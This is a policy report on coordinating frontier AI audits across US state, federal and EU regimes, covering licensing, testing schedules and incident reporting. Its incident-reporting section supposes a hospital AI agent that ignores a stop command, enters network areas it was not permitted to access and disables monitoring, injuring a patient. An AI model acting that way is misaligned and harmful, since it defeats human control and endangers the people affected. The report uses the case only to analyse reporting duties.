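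Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its staff use, and report to the government and the company at least every six months. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO could therefore fail a company for making promises that were too weak, even if the company had kept them all.

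To get a licence, an IVO would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

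Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the law sets one public standard. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also likes the flexibility of licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The threat of losing a licence would matter a lot, because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct.

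Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The bill's text is less clear, because "new" could mean duties that states adopt later or any duties beyond the federal ones.

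If Section 9 reaches existing laws, it would open two coverage gaps:

- Smaller models: the federal duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Section 9 protects developers of AI models of any size. Neither the states nor the under secretary could then extend audits to a company whose models were all below the line, where Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases fall.
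- Start dates: Section 9 has no delayed start, but the federal audit duty would begin a year after enactment. Very large developers would have at least a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence before they had to hire one. State duties could therefore end before the federal ones began.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On November 19 she published an outline but not the full text. The outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the rewrite's chances, though a president who wants light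 federal rules could still veto it.

Federal law would then set a minimum, and states could fill both gaps. But somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The July bill and the Illinois act show how hard that could be. The federal bill treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, while Illinois does so only if someone is killed or injured. But Illinois would audit a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years, and the federal bill would not. A court would have no good way to decide which law is more protective overall, so the rewrite should compare the laws duty by duty.

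### Anthropic's bill and unlicensed evaluators

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require outside evaluators and displace some state rules on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

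Evaluators would not need a licence under Anthropic's AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. Developers could then choose the least demanding auditor within a single national regime, so preemption alone wouldn't solve the problem.

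Bullock also called the bill "pretty reasonable" in comments that thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors employed continuously and giving them better access to information. He added that someone who distrusts the executive branch might sensibly want to limit its powers to write rules and shut models down.

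The same worry applies to licensing, because an administration could refuse a licence to an evaluator that had embarrassed it or that a favoured company disliked. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. Licensing could also worsen the shortage of evaluators at first, although the FRONTIER Act would at least have GAO report on the market every year. Both risks seem worth accepting when the law lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

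Anthropic has said it will revise its draft bill. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that preemption should be narrow and that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Narrow preemption and a state role could restore some quality control. But if an evaluator approved in one state could work for developers everywhere, developers would look for evaluators from the state with the lowest standards, so Congress would still need to set a minimum.

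### One national rule or state minimums

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one harmonised approach. He said at a December panel that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses most and could lead some to leave difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group attributes to faster AI adoption.

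These arguments are weak for frontier audits. The $600 billion figure covers state AI laws of all kinds, and the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies. The three state acts share most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine says they are already a de facto national standard.

A better argument for a national rule is that the risks cross state lines and few people can assess them. A single federal regulator could hire these experts and give them access to classified information, while fifty states would compete for the same people. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. When it endorsed California's law, Anthropic (2025) also said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state rules.

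Supporters of state minimums reply that Congress has not acted and that states can try different approaches. In June 2026, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove preemption from an earlier draft of the federal bill (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). That draft's limits on state laws would have expired after three years (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date.

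State rules also serve as a backup if federal policy changes. In autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers and reversed itself 17 days later. If a federal regulator lost interest in audits just as quickly, state laws that had survived preemption would still apply.

The best arrangement is probably to combine federal minimum standards with state recognition of federal audits. States could set stricter rules, but Congress would require them to accept a federal audit for the duties it covers and limit their own audits to the rest. A developer would pay for one main audit plus any state additions. Recognition clauses may also help state laws survive if Congress doesn't say what happens to them. Morrison Foerster explains that such clauses ease conflicts between state and federal duties, which weakens the case for implied preemption, where a court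 finds that federal law overrides state law even though Congress didn't expressly say so.

### How chemical regulators share data

Chemical regulators have shared raw results for decades. In 1981 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a binding decision called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept its data when they assess the chemical. More than 40 countries now take part, including non-members such as India and South Africa.

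The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. This system is the main source of those savings. The estimate depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated.

Each country still draws its own conclusions from the data. The EU decided in 2004 to withdraw approval for the weedkiller atrazine, while the US still allows it. Regulators can therefore share tests even when they disagree about acceptable risk.

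They also inspect the laboratories. In the 1970s US officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had fabricated safety data, and the rules on good laboratory practice were largely a response to such cases. A 1989 OECD decision requires every participating country to inspect its own laboratories and audit individual studies. Inspectors from other countries then evaluate its inspection programme.

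AI has few agreed tests, and nobody inspects the evaluators, so regimes can't yet copy this system in full. As a first step, each institute's staff could visit the others and watch them run a few shared tests.

### What happened when aviation authorities relied on each other

Aviation authorities rely on each other's conclusions. When one authority certifies an aircraft, others may approve it after checking only selected issues. The US and the EU have had an agreement on this in force since 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, approved the aircraft later that month.

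Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. An early safety analysis had put the software's limit at 0.6 degrees of tail movement per activation. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA staff responsible for the review didn't know. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's review, which was based partly on out-of-date information.

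The FAA had also delegated much of its work to Boeing. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing employees acting for the FAA were responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016. So EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing's staff. An AI regime that accepts compliance with the EU AI Act could create a similar chain, because developers evaluate their own models under the Act.

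After the second crash, other authorities stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, EASA on March 12 and the FAA on March 13. EASA then did its own design review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by a method the FAA had not approved. EASA also said it would review American designs more closely in future, but the US-EU agreement stayed in force.

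A full European review in 2017 might have missed the fault too, since EASA would have depended on Boeing for much of its information. The more useful lesson for AI is that EASA could stop relying on the FAA because it still had its own engineers and test pilots. A regime that accepted others' evaluations and let its own testers go could not do this.

### An equivalence test for one audit

Suppose a developer asks a US state in March 2029 to accept an audit the developer commissioned under another country's law. The state's audit requirement is like Illinois's, but its law allows recognition of foreign audits. The foreign auditor finished in September 2028.

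| Criterion | Question | What the state finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the audit cover the same models, risks and stages? | It covers two released models and the same risks, but not internal use | Partial pass |
| Strictness | Would the auditor object to everything that the state's own auditor would? | The duties are similar, and the auditor reports every material deviation | Pass |
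| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor, and does it have other business with the developer? | The developer paid a fixed fee, and the auditor sells it nothing else | Pass |
| Access | Could the auditor see the evidence it needed? | It read unredacted records and interviewed staff in private | Pass |
| Date | Has anything important changed since the audit? | The developer retrained one of the two models in January 2029 | Pass for one model |
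| Remedy | Can anyone make the developer fix the problems? | The foreign regulator can impose fines, but can't share the full report with the state | Fail, unless the state adds conditions |

The state should accept the audit for the unchanged model and require a supplementary audit of the retrained model and of internal use. If a new full audit would cost $2 million and the supplement would cost $800,000, the developer would save $1.2 million. To supply the missing remedy, the state should require the developer to send it the full report. It should also treat any failure to fix the problems the auditor finds as a breach of state law, as Illinois would treat a breach of a designated federal rule.

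Failures of independence or access are more serious. If the developer also paid the auditor $10 million a year for consulting, the state would have little reason to trust any of the auditor's conclusions. It should reject them and use the underlying records only after checking a sample. If the auditor saw only documents that the developer selected, the state should reject any conclusion that depends on evidence the auditor did not see.

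The developer should have to prove that the audit meets each criterion, since it has the documents and benefits if the audit is accepted. The state should publish its reasons and let each acceptance expire after a year. It should also recheck a random one in ten of the audits it accepts, so that no auditor can be sure its work won't be rechecked.

Under a looser rule that accepted any independent audit, the developer could have submitted the September report and done nothing more. Nobody would have audited the retrained model or the company's internal use, and the developer would have had a reason to get its audit in the same country the following year. Under the six criteria, it would gain little by choosing a country with a narrower audit, because it would have to pay for the missing parts anyway.

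## How to divide and schedule the testing of a single model

Comparing a finished audit with another regime's rules takes time, and some of the work often has to be redone. The bodies that test a model can avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand who will test what. They need to decide who is best placed to run each test, how far the others will rely on the results, and how to finish all the tests before release.

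### Public or private testers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide any audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different bodies can do each task, and they propose three steps for choosing them:

1. Criticality: find out how severe and uncertain the risk is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify the developer's claims. The higher these are, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
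2. Efficiency: find out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits and little secret information.
3. Suitable auditors: choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit the answers to steps 1 and 2.

These steps come from nine case studies, eight on American regimes and one on the EU's rules for large online platforms. The American cases include aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. In aviation, government staff take part in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

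The researchers also scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as potential harm, secrecy and market concentration. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while radio devices and accounting both averaged 1.43. Governments generally do more of the auditing themselves in the high-scoring industries. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be, so the scores can't determine how much of the testing governments should do.

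The case studies show what governments do, but the researchers didn't measure how effective the audits were. Some of their measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure how much the public cares about a risk. I'd treat the three steps as a sensible checklist with some support from practice.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing frontier AI for critical risks when the tests require sensitive information or deep access to the model. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmark tests, under public oversight. A government institute would therefore test whether a model without safeguards can help someone make a biological weapon. A private auditor could check whether the company followed its own framework. A private evaluator with social scientists on its staff could run a manipulation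 test, if the test needs little sensitive information.

Governments may not have enough people to do their share of the testing. The researchers estimate that gathering evidence on a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors, and that a jurisdiction like the US could need hundreds of staff. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year. This gave 100–200 people based on medical device regulation, 600–900 based on aviation, and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The range is too wide to set a budget, but even 100 people would strain CAISI's $10 million a year. Private evaluators will probably have to do some of the critical tests for now.

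### What to do jointly, align, share or keep separate

Two public bodies can still get in each other's way. Thurnherr and colleagues sort the work of the EU's AI Office and the UK institute into four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration: the two bodies work as one team. This suits urgent problems that involve little secrecy or that neither can solve alone. They could test a model together after its release, for example.
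- Coordination: each body does its own work but adapts it to the other's. They could agree on who evaluates which systems, and the AI Office could draw on the UK's progress in testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- Communication: each tells the other what it has found, without expecting the other to change its plans. Incident reports and testing tools suit this level.
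- Separation: each acts alone because the information is sensitive, joint work would cost too much, or their priorities differ. Pre-release tests on national security threats are the main example.

Separation can also be deliberate redundancy. The brief suggests that when a test method is uncertain, both bodies interpret the results independently, so that a disagreement reveals the uncertainty.

The weakness of this scheme is that it recommends coordination mainly where secrecy matters little and would keep separate the tests where a gap could do the most harm. If the UK and the EU each kept their plans for biological tests to themselves, each might assume the other was running them. They can tell each other which risks they will test, on which model version and when, while keeping the questions and results secret. The brief allows for something like this when it suggests aligning the less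 sensitive parts of sensitive evaluations.

The brief dates from March 2025, before the AI Office had carried out any technical evaluations, so its proposed division of labour was untested.

### Lead, parallel and backstop testing

Bodies that have agreed to coordinate can do so in three main ways. Nobody appears to have compared these for frontier AI, so the table is based on reasoning about how each would work.

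| Arrangement | Effect on gaps | Effect on delay | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead: one body tests and the others rely on its results | Few gaps if the lead covers everything, but its mistakes affect everyone | Short if the others accept the results; long if they wait and then test again | Only one body needs full access, but the others must trust what it tells them |
| Parallel: several bodies test at once, each with agreed risks | Gaps appear where the split leaves something out or one body drops its part | Shortest, because the slowest test sets the length | More people have access, though each may need only part of it |
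| Backstop: a second body tests only if the first doesn't or can't | Closes gaps if it notices them and acts in time | None if the first body does its job; considerable if the backstop starts from nothing | The second body needs access only when it steps in, but must know enough to see when that is |

Having one body lead the testing for a risk makes most sense when that body has information it can't share, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmarks. Parallel testing is better for most other risks because there is little time before release and evaluators have different skills. The AI Office's power under Article 92 to evaluate a model itself is a backstop, which would help before a release only if the office learned of a gap in testing early and had testers ready.

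The bodies could combine these arrangements. For example, they could split the risks between them, name a lead for cyber, and name a backup tester for each test in case the first one drops out.

### A release day by day

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in revenue plans to release a closed model in 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The company has signed the EU Code and will sell the model in Europe. It has agreed to give the US government 30 days of access before release.

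*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified cyber benchmarks to decide which models the president's June order covers. In this example, CAISI runs the government's tests during the 30 days under its own agreement with the company.

The Code, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If day 1 is a Monday and there are no public holidays, the 30 days contain 22 business days, which is enough for a full evaluation but not for the search for evaluators as well. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days, so the company must start the search at least four weeks before day 1.

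| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The company finds a private evaluator and tests earlier checkpoints. The US government runs its classified benchmarks and designates the model. |
| 1 (Monday) | The company gives the final checkpoint, with and without safeguards, to CAISI, UK AISI and the private evaluator. All of them agree on a draft list of who tests what. |
| 2–5 | The testers set up their tools, run a few shared tasks and report any problems with access. |
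| 8–19 | The outside testers run their main tests while the company completes its own tests of all four risks in the Code. |
| 17 | Under the Code, the company must have confirmed its safety framework by now, two weeks before release. |
| 22–26 | Each tester writes down its findings, and then they compare them. The 20 business days end on day 26. |
| 29–30 | The testers recheck any safeguards that the company has changed and sign the final list. The company decides whether to release the model. |
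| 31 (Wednesday) | The model goes on sale. The company gives the AI Office its Model Report and publishes its transparency report for the three states. |
| 52 (Wednesday) | The full Model Report is due if the company filed an interim one on day 31. |

Serious findings should go to the company immediately, without waiting for day 22. The last two business days are enough to recheck a filter but not to retrain the model, so the release should be delayed if a fault requires retraining.

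The Model Report must include the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also describe the access and other resources the evaluators had. The company can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The Code forbids redactions unless national security law requires them, so the AI Office might never see the results of the classified American tests.

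The states' transparency reports are less demanding. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the company can include the required information in a system card (the technical document that usually accompanies a new model), but its risk assessment summaries must be machine-readable. One card should serve all three states because their laws are so similar.

The presidential order also envisages releasing the model to "trusted partners" before the public, a stage this example leaves out. If American partners began using the model on day 31 and European sales began on day 61, the Illinois report would still be due on day 31, because the partners' use counts as deployment. The EU report would be due on day 61.

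### How many staff days sharing would save

The following estimates are illustrative. They assume that:

- a full test of one risk takes six people 20 business days, or 120 staff days, using half the dozen auditors that Stein and colleagues give as an upper figure;
- each full outside test takes 15 days of the developer's staff time for access and questions;
- rerunning a sample of another body's test takes 20 staff days;
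- agreeing on a split and keeping to it takes 30 staff days.

"Weapons" in the table means the Code's category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Work (assumed staff days) | Separate testing | Shared testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests of all four risks | 480 | 480 |
| CAISI | 240: weapons, cyber | 240: weapons, cyber |
| UK AISI | 360: weapons, cyber, loss of control | 260: weapons, loss of control, sample of cyber |
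| Private evaluator | 240: cyber, loss of control | 140: manipulation, sample of loss of control |
| Developer's support for outside testers | 105 | 75 |
| Coordination | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,425 | 1,225 |

Sharing saves 200 staff days, or 14%. If each test took 12 people instead of six, the saving would be 16%. The saving is modest because the developer still tests everything and two government institutes still test for weapons, where a missed fault could be catastrophic.

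The bigger gain is in coverage. When each body chose its own tests, three tested cyber capabilities and no outside body tested manipulation. Adding an outside manipulation test to the separate plan would raise its total to 1,560 staff days.

The shared plan has one full outside cyber test instead of three. If that seems too risky, UK AISI could replace its sample with a full test that uses a different method. The total would rise to 1,340 staff days, still 85 fewer than under separate testing. The sample requires CAISI to set aside some unclassified tasks for UK AISI to rerun.

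### What is lost if the US tests first

If the White House repeats its September 2026 request to test new models first, and the Americans get the first 20 of the 30 days, both UK AISI and the private evaluator will have to wait. Day 20 is a Saturday, so they will start on day 22 and have seven business days left, about a third of the period described as appropriate in the Code.

In the shared plan, UK AISI and the private evaluator run three full tests, which need 360 staff days. Three teams of six can do only 126 staff days in seven business days. Finishing in that time would take about 17 people per team, and some work, such as a study of how much a model helps novices with laboratory tasks, takes time even with more supervisors. The testers also need to stop on day 26 to leave two days for rechecking changed safeguards.

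The effect would be worst for loss of control and manipulation, because CAISI doesn't test for them in this plan. The Code requires qualified outside evaluators with adequate time for each risk, unless an exemption applies. CAISI's tests might meet this requirement for weapons and cyber. For the other two risks, the company would have to tell the AI Office that the evaluators had only seven business days.

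The company could instead delay the release. If the other testers got 20 business days from day 22, they would finish on day 47, a Friday, and the model could go on sale on day 50, almost three weeks late. With a ten-day American head start, the others would have 14 business days within the original window, or the release would move to day 39 if they took all 20. The longest head start that fits the original schedule is two business days. A longer one would require a longer access period or a copy of a late checkpoint that the other testers can use to prepare.

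### One incident and the reports it triggers

Suppose the company releases the model on time, and a hospital in Lyon later uses an agent built on the model to maintain its computer network. The agent ignores a command to stop, breaks into a part of the network it has no permission to enter, and turns off some monitoring equipment. A patient is seriously injured before staff regain control. The equipment is working again within an hour. The company learns all this at noon on a Monday, and by noon on Wednesday it has concluded that the event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

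The Illinois act counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Its reporting duty doesn't depend on where the harm occurs, so an injury in France counts. The example assumes that California and New York treat the incident the same way.

| Where the first report goes | Deadline | Due in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Thursday, noon |
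| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Saturday, noon |
| EU: AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday |
| California: Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Tuesday, two weeks later |

The EU and Illinois deadlines come directly from the Code and the act. The California and New York deadlines come from Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, which predates New York's amendments of March 2026, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law kept the 72-hour rule. A company should check the amended act for what starts the 72 hours, because a deadline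 that runs from "determination" gives companies a reason to investigate slowly.

Small changes in the facts would change the deadlines. Without the break-in, the EU deadline would be 15 days, or 10 if the patient had died. If the agent were still running and posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Illinois would require the company to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California has a similar 24-hour rule.

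After the first report, the EU requires the company to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Illinois lets the company amend its first report but doesn't require it to.

A single form could replace all the first reports. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. The EU's initial report also covers the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A shared form would include all of these items, a checkbox for each law's definition and another for whether the incident involved internal use.

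If the company sent this form to every recipient by Thursday noon, it would meet all the deadlines. California would get its report 12 days early, though with less information. The form should therefore let the company mark items as unknown, as the Code already does. The form couldn't replace the 24-hour warning or the EU's later reports.

The form also shouldn't make the company classify the incident too early. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers safety incidents but not security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related. By Thursday, the company may not know whether the hospital's agent ignored the stop command because of a flaw in its training or because an attacker had planted instructions for it.

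The authorities could probably introduce such a form without new legislation. Illinois law leaves the design of the reporting mechanism to the state agency, and the Code lists the information required without prescribing a form. New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, so a suitable federal form might work there too. The authorities would first need to agree on confidentiality, because a report exempt from public records requests in Illinois might not be exempt everywhere else.

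### When each body assumes that another ran the test

Suppose that, under the shared testing plan, two of the private evaluator's specialists fall ill on day 12, so the evaluator drops the manipulation test. It tells its contact at the company, who is busy with the release and doesn't pass the message on. CAISI and UK AISI don't test for manipulation because the plan gives that test to the private evaluator. On day 31 the company's transparency report states, truthfully, that three outside organisations tested the model. Everyone except the evaluator and its contact then believes that one of those organisations tested for manipulation.

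A division of labour makes this mistake more likely, because each body has a good reason not to run the missing test. The remedy is a signed list of who tested what and what nobody tested. The company would keep the list and every tester would have a copy. It should follow these rules:

1. The list starts with the risks and versions that need testing, so a missing test leaves a visible blank.
2. Each tester signs only for its own work, and gives the exact version, the dates and any limits on its access.
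3. A tester that drops or shortens a test tells everyone on the list within one business day.
4. A named senior employee at the company signs for the whole list, including the blanks.
5. Secret tests appear on the list without their questions or results.
6. If the company changes the model, every affected entry becomes blank until a tester confirms that its result still holds.

In this case, the final list might look like this:

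| Risk or version | Outside tester | Limits | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CAISI and UK AISI | None reported | Both test leads |
| Cyber | CAISI; UK AISI reran a sample | Classified results; UK AISI saw only the unclassified tasks | Both test leads |
| Loss of control | UK AISI; private evaluator reran a sample | No access to the version that the company's staff use | Both test leads |
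| Manipulation | Nobody | Private evaluator stopped on day 12; company tested in English only | Company |
| Version used by the company's staff | Nobody | Company's own tests only | Company |

Existing rules require parts of this. If a company uses no outside evaluator, the Code requires it to justify that in its Model Report, and Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit report. But the company may submit the Model Report on the day of release or later, and the audit covers the past year. The signed list would show the blank for manipulation by day 15, because day 12 is a Friday and the evaluator has one business day to report the change.

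The company could then find another evaluator, delay the release or go ahead and disclose the gap. If it wanted to go ahead, the AI Office could ask for more information and, if the conditions of Article 92 were met, run the test itself. A new evaluator that started on day 16 would have only 11 business days before day 31, so the plan should name each test's backstop on day 1.

Testers may worry that a signature makes them liable for faults they missed. They should therefore certify only that they ran the described test on the stated version of the model, with the stated limits. A signature can't show that the test was good, so readers would still need the full report.

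The company should publish the list, with sensitive details removed. The Illinois General Assembly text bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the company listed a cyber test that it knew had not taken place, the attorney general could have a case against it. The state's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't generally include manipulation, so a false entry about a manipulation test might go unpunished in Illinois.

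## Which bodies can coordinate the regimes, and how

A signed list of tests works only if someone gets the testers to agree on it before each release. No existing body can order all of them to agree. Several can bring some of them together, but most depend on their members' goodwill.

### The international network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the widest group of government testers. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). In the founding mission statement, the members agreed to cooperate "in line with our mandates", so each institute kept the powers and limits its own government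 had given it.

The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected a new focus on the science of measurement. Dropping the word "safety" may also have made it easier for the US to stay, since the Trump administration had already removed the word from its own institute's name.

Besides its joint tests, the network's main product is the evaluation guidance it completed in July 2026, when members met industry and civil society groups in Seoul. UK AISI lists questions the participants left open, including what evaluators should share with each other and how flexible a common report template should be. Members would have to answer both before they could routinely use each other's results.

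The network has no power over its members or developers, so it can't demand a model, assign a test or make an institute publish its findings. The EU's AI Office can compel access to models under EU law, but not on behalf of other members. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain. Both countries belonged to the network, but membership gave Britain no right to the models. China isn't a member, but it has a rough counterpart to the network's institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several Chinese research bodies.

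### Agreements between two governments

Britain and the US signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their institutes would test at least one model together and exchange staff. The institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within the year. Britain made a similar arrangement with Canada, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes its purpose as deepening existing links between their institutes.

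Two institutes can start work under such an agreement within weeks, because it needs no legislation. But an institute can promise only what it controls, so an agreement meant to protect access needs the signature of someone with the authority to restrict it. The September request, for example, came from the White House, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so even a well-drafted agreement between CAISI and the British institute might not have stopped it.

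A private company could also test models for several governments at once. In February 2025, Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced that the company would test models for the American institute and that developers could share the results with other institutes in the network. This would save each government from building its own testing infrastructure, but they would all miss whatever Scale's tests missed. Four months later Meta, which develops models itself, bought 49% of Scale, so any government that had relied on Scale would have had to reconsider whether the company was independent.

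### Associations of developers and evaluators

The developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This could help close gaps, because a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn its rivals before any regulator has written a test for it.

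The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outsiders. A company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work. Outsiders may confirm either assessment, apply their own methods or supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which the company decides. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks NIST to draw on the Forum's reports when writing a standard for testing. The Forum's members know more about testing these models than almost anyone, but the standard would apply to them, so NIST also needs advice from evaluators who don't work for them.

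Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common assessment fund, with the Forum's founding members providing the first money. Evaluators would then not depend on fees from the companies they were testing. But if the companies controlled the fund, they could together cut off an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. The fund would therefore need a board the companies didn't appoint and contributions they couldn't withdraw at will.

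Evaluators have an association too, the AI Evaluator Forum, which the research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. The forum's open letter from researchers on evaluators' access, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also calls on each developer to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them share how their conclusions differ. If developers agreed, disagreements between evaluators would become public instead of staying in private meetings.

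Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is too weak to establish independence. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the company under test. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly prohibit control by one, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that no such standard can remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Showing that these faults had distorted a particular evaluation would take other evidence. The Forum could easily fix most of them, for example by requiring a waiting period after employment and making evaluators report job offers, as many professional bodies do.

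The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is working on standards for audits. Brundage says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts. The NIST AI Consortium has about 280 member organisations and has task groups on testing, documentation, and chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell whether the consortium has coordinated anything.

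### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

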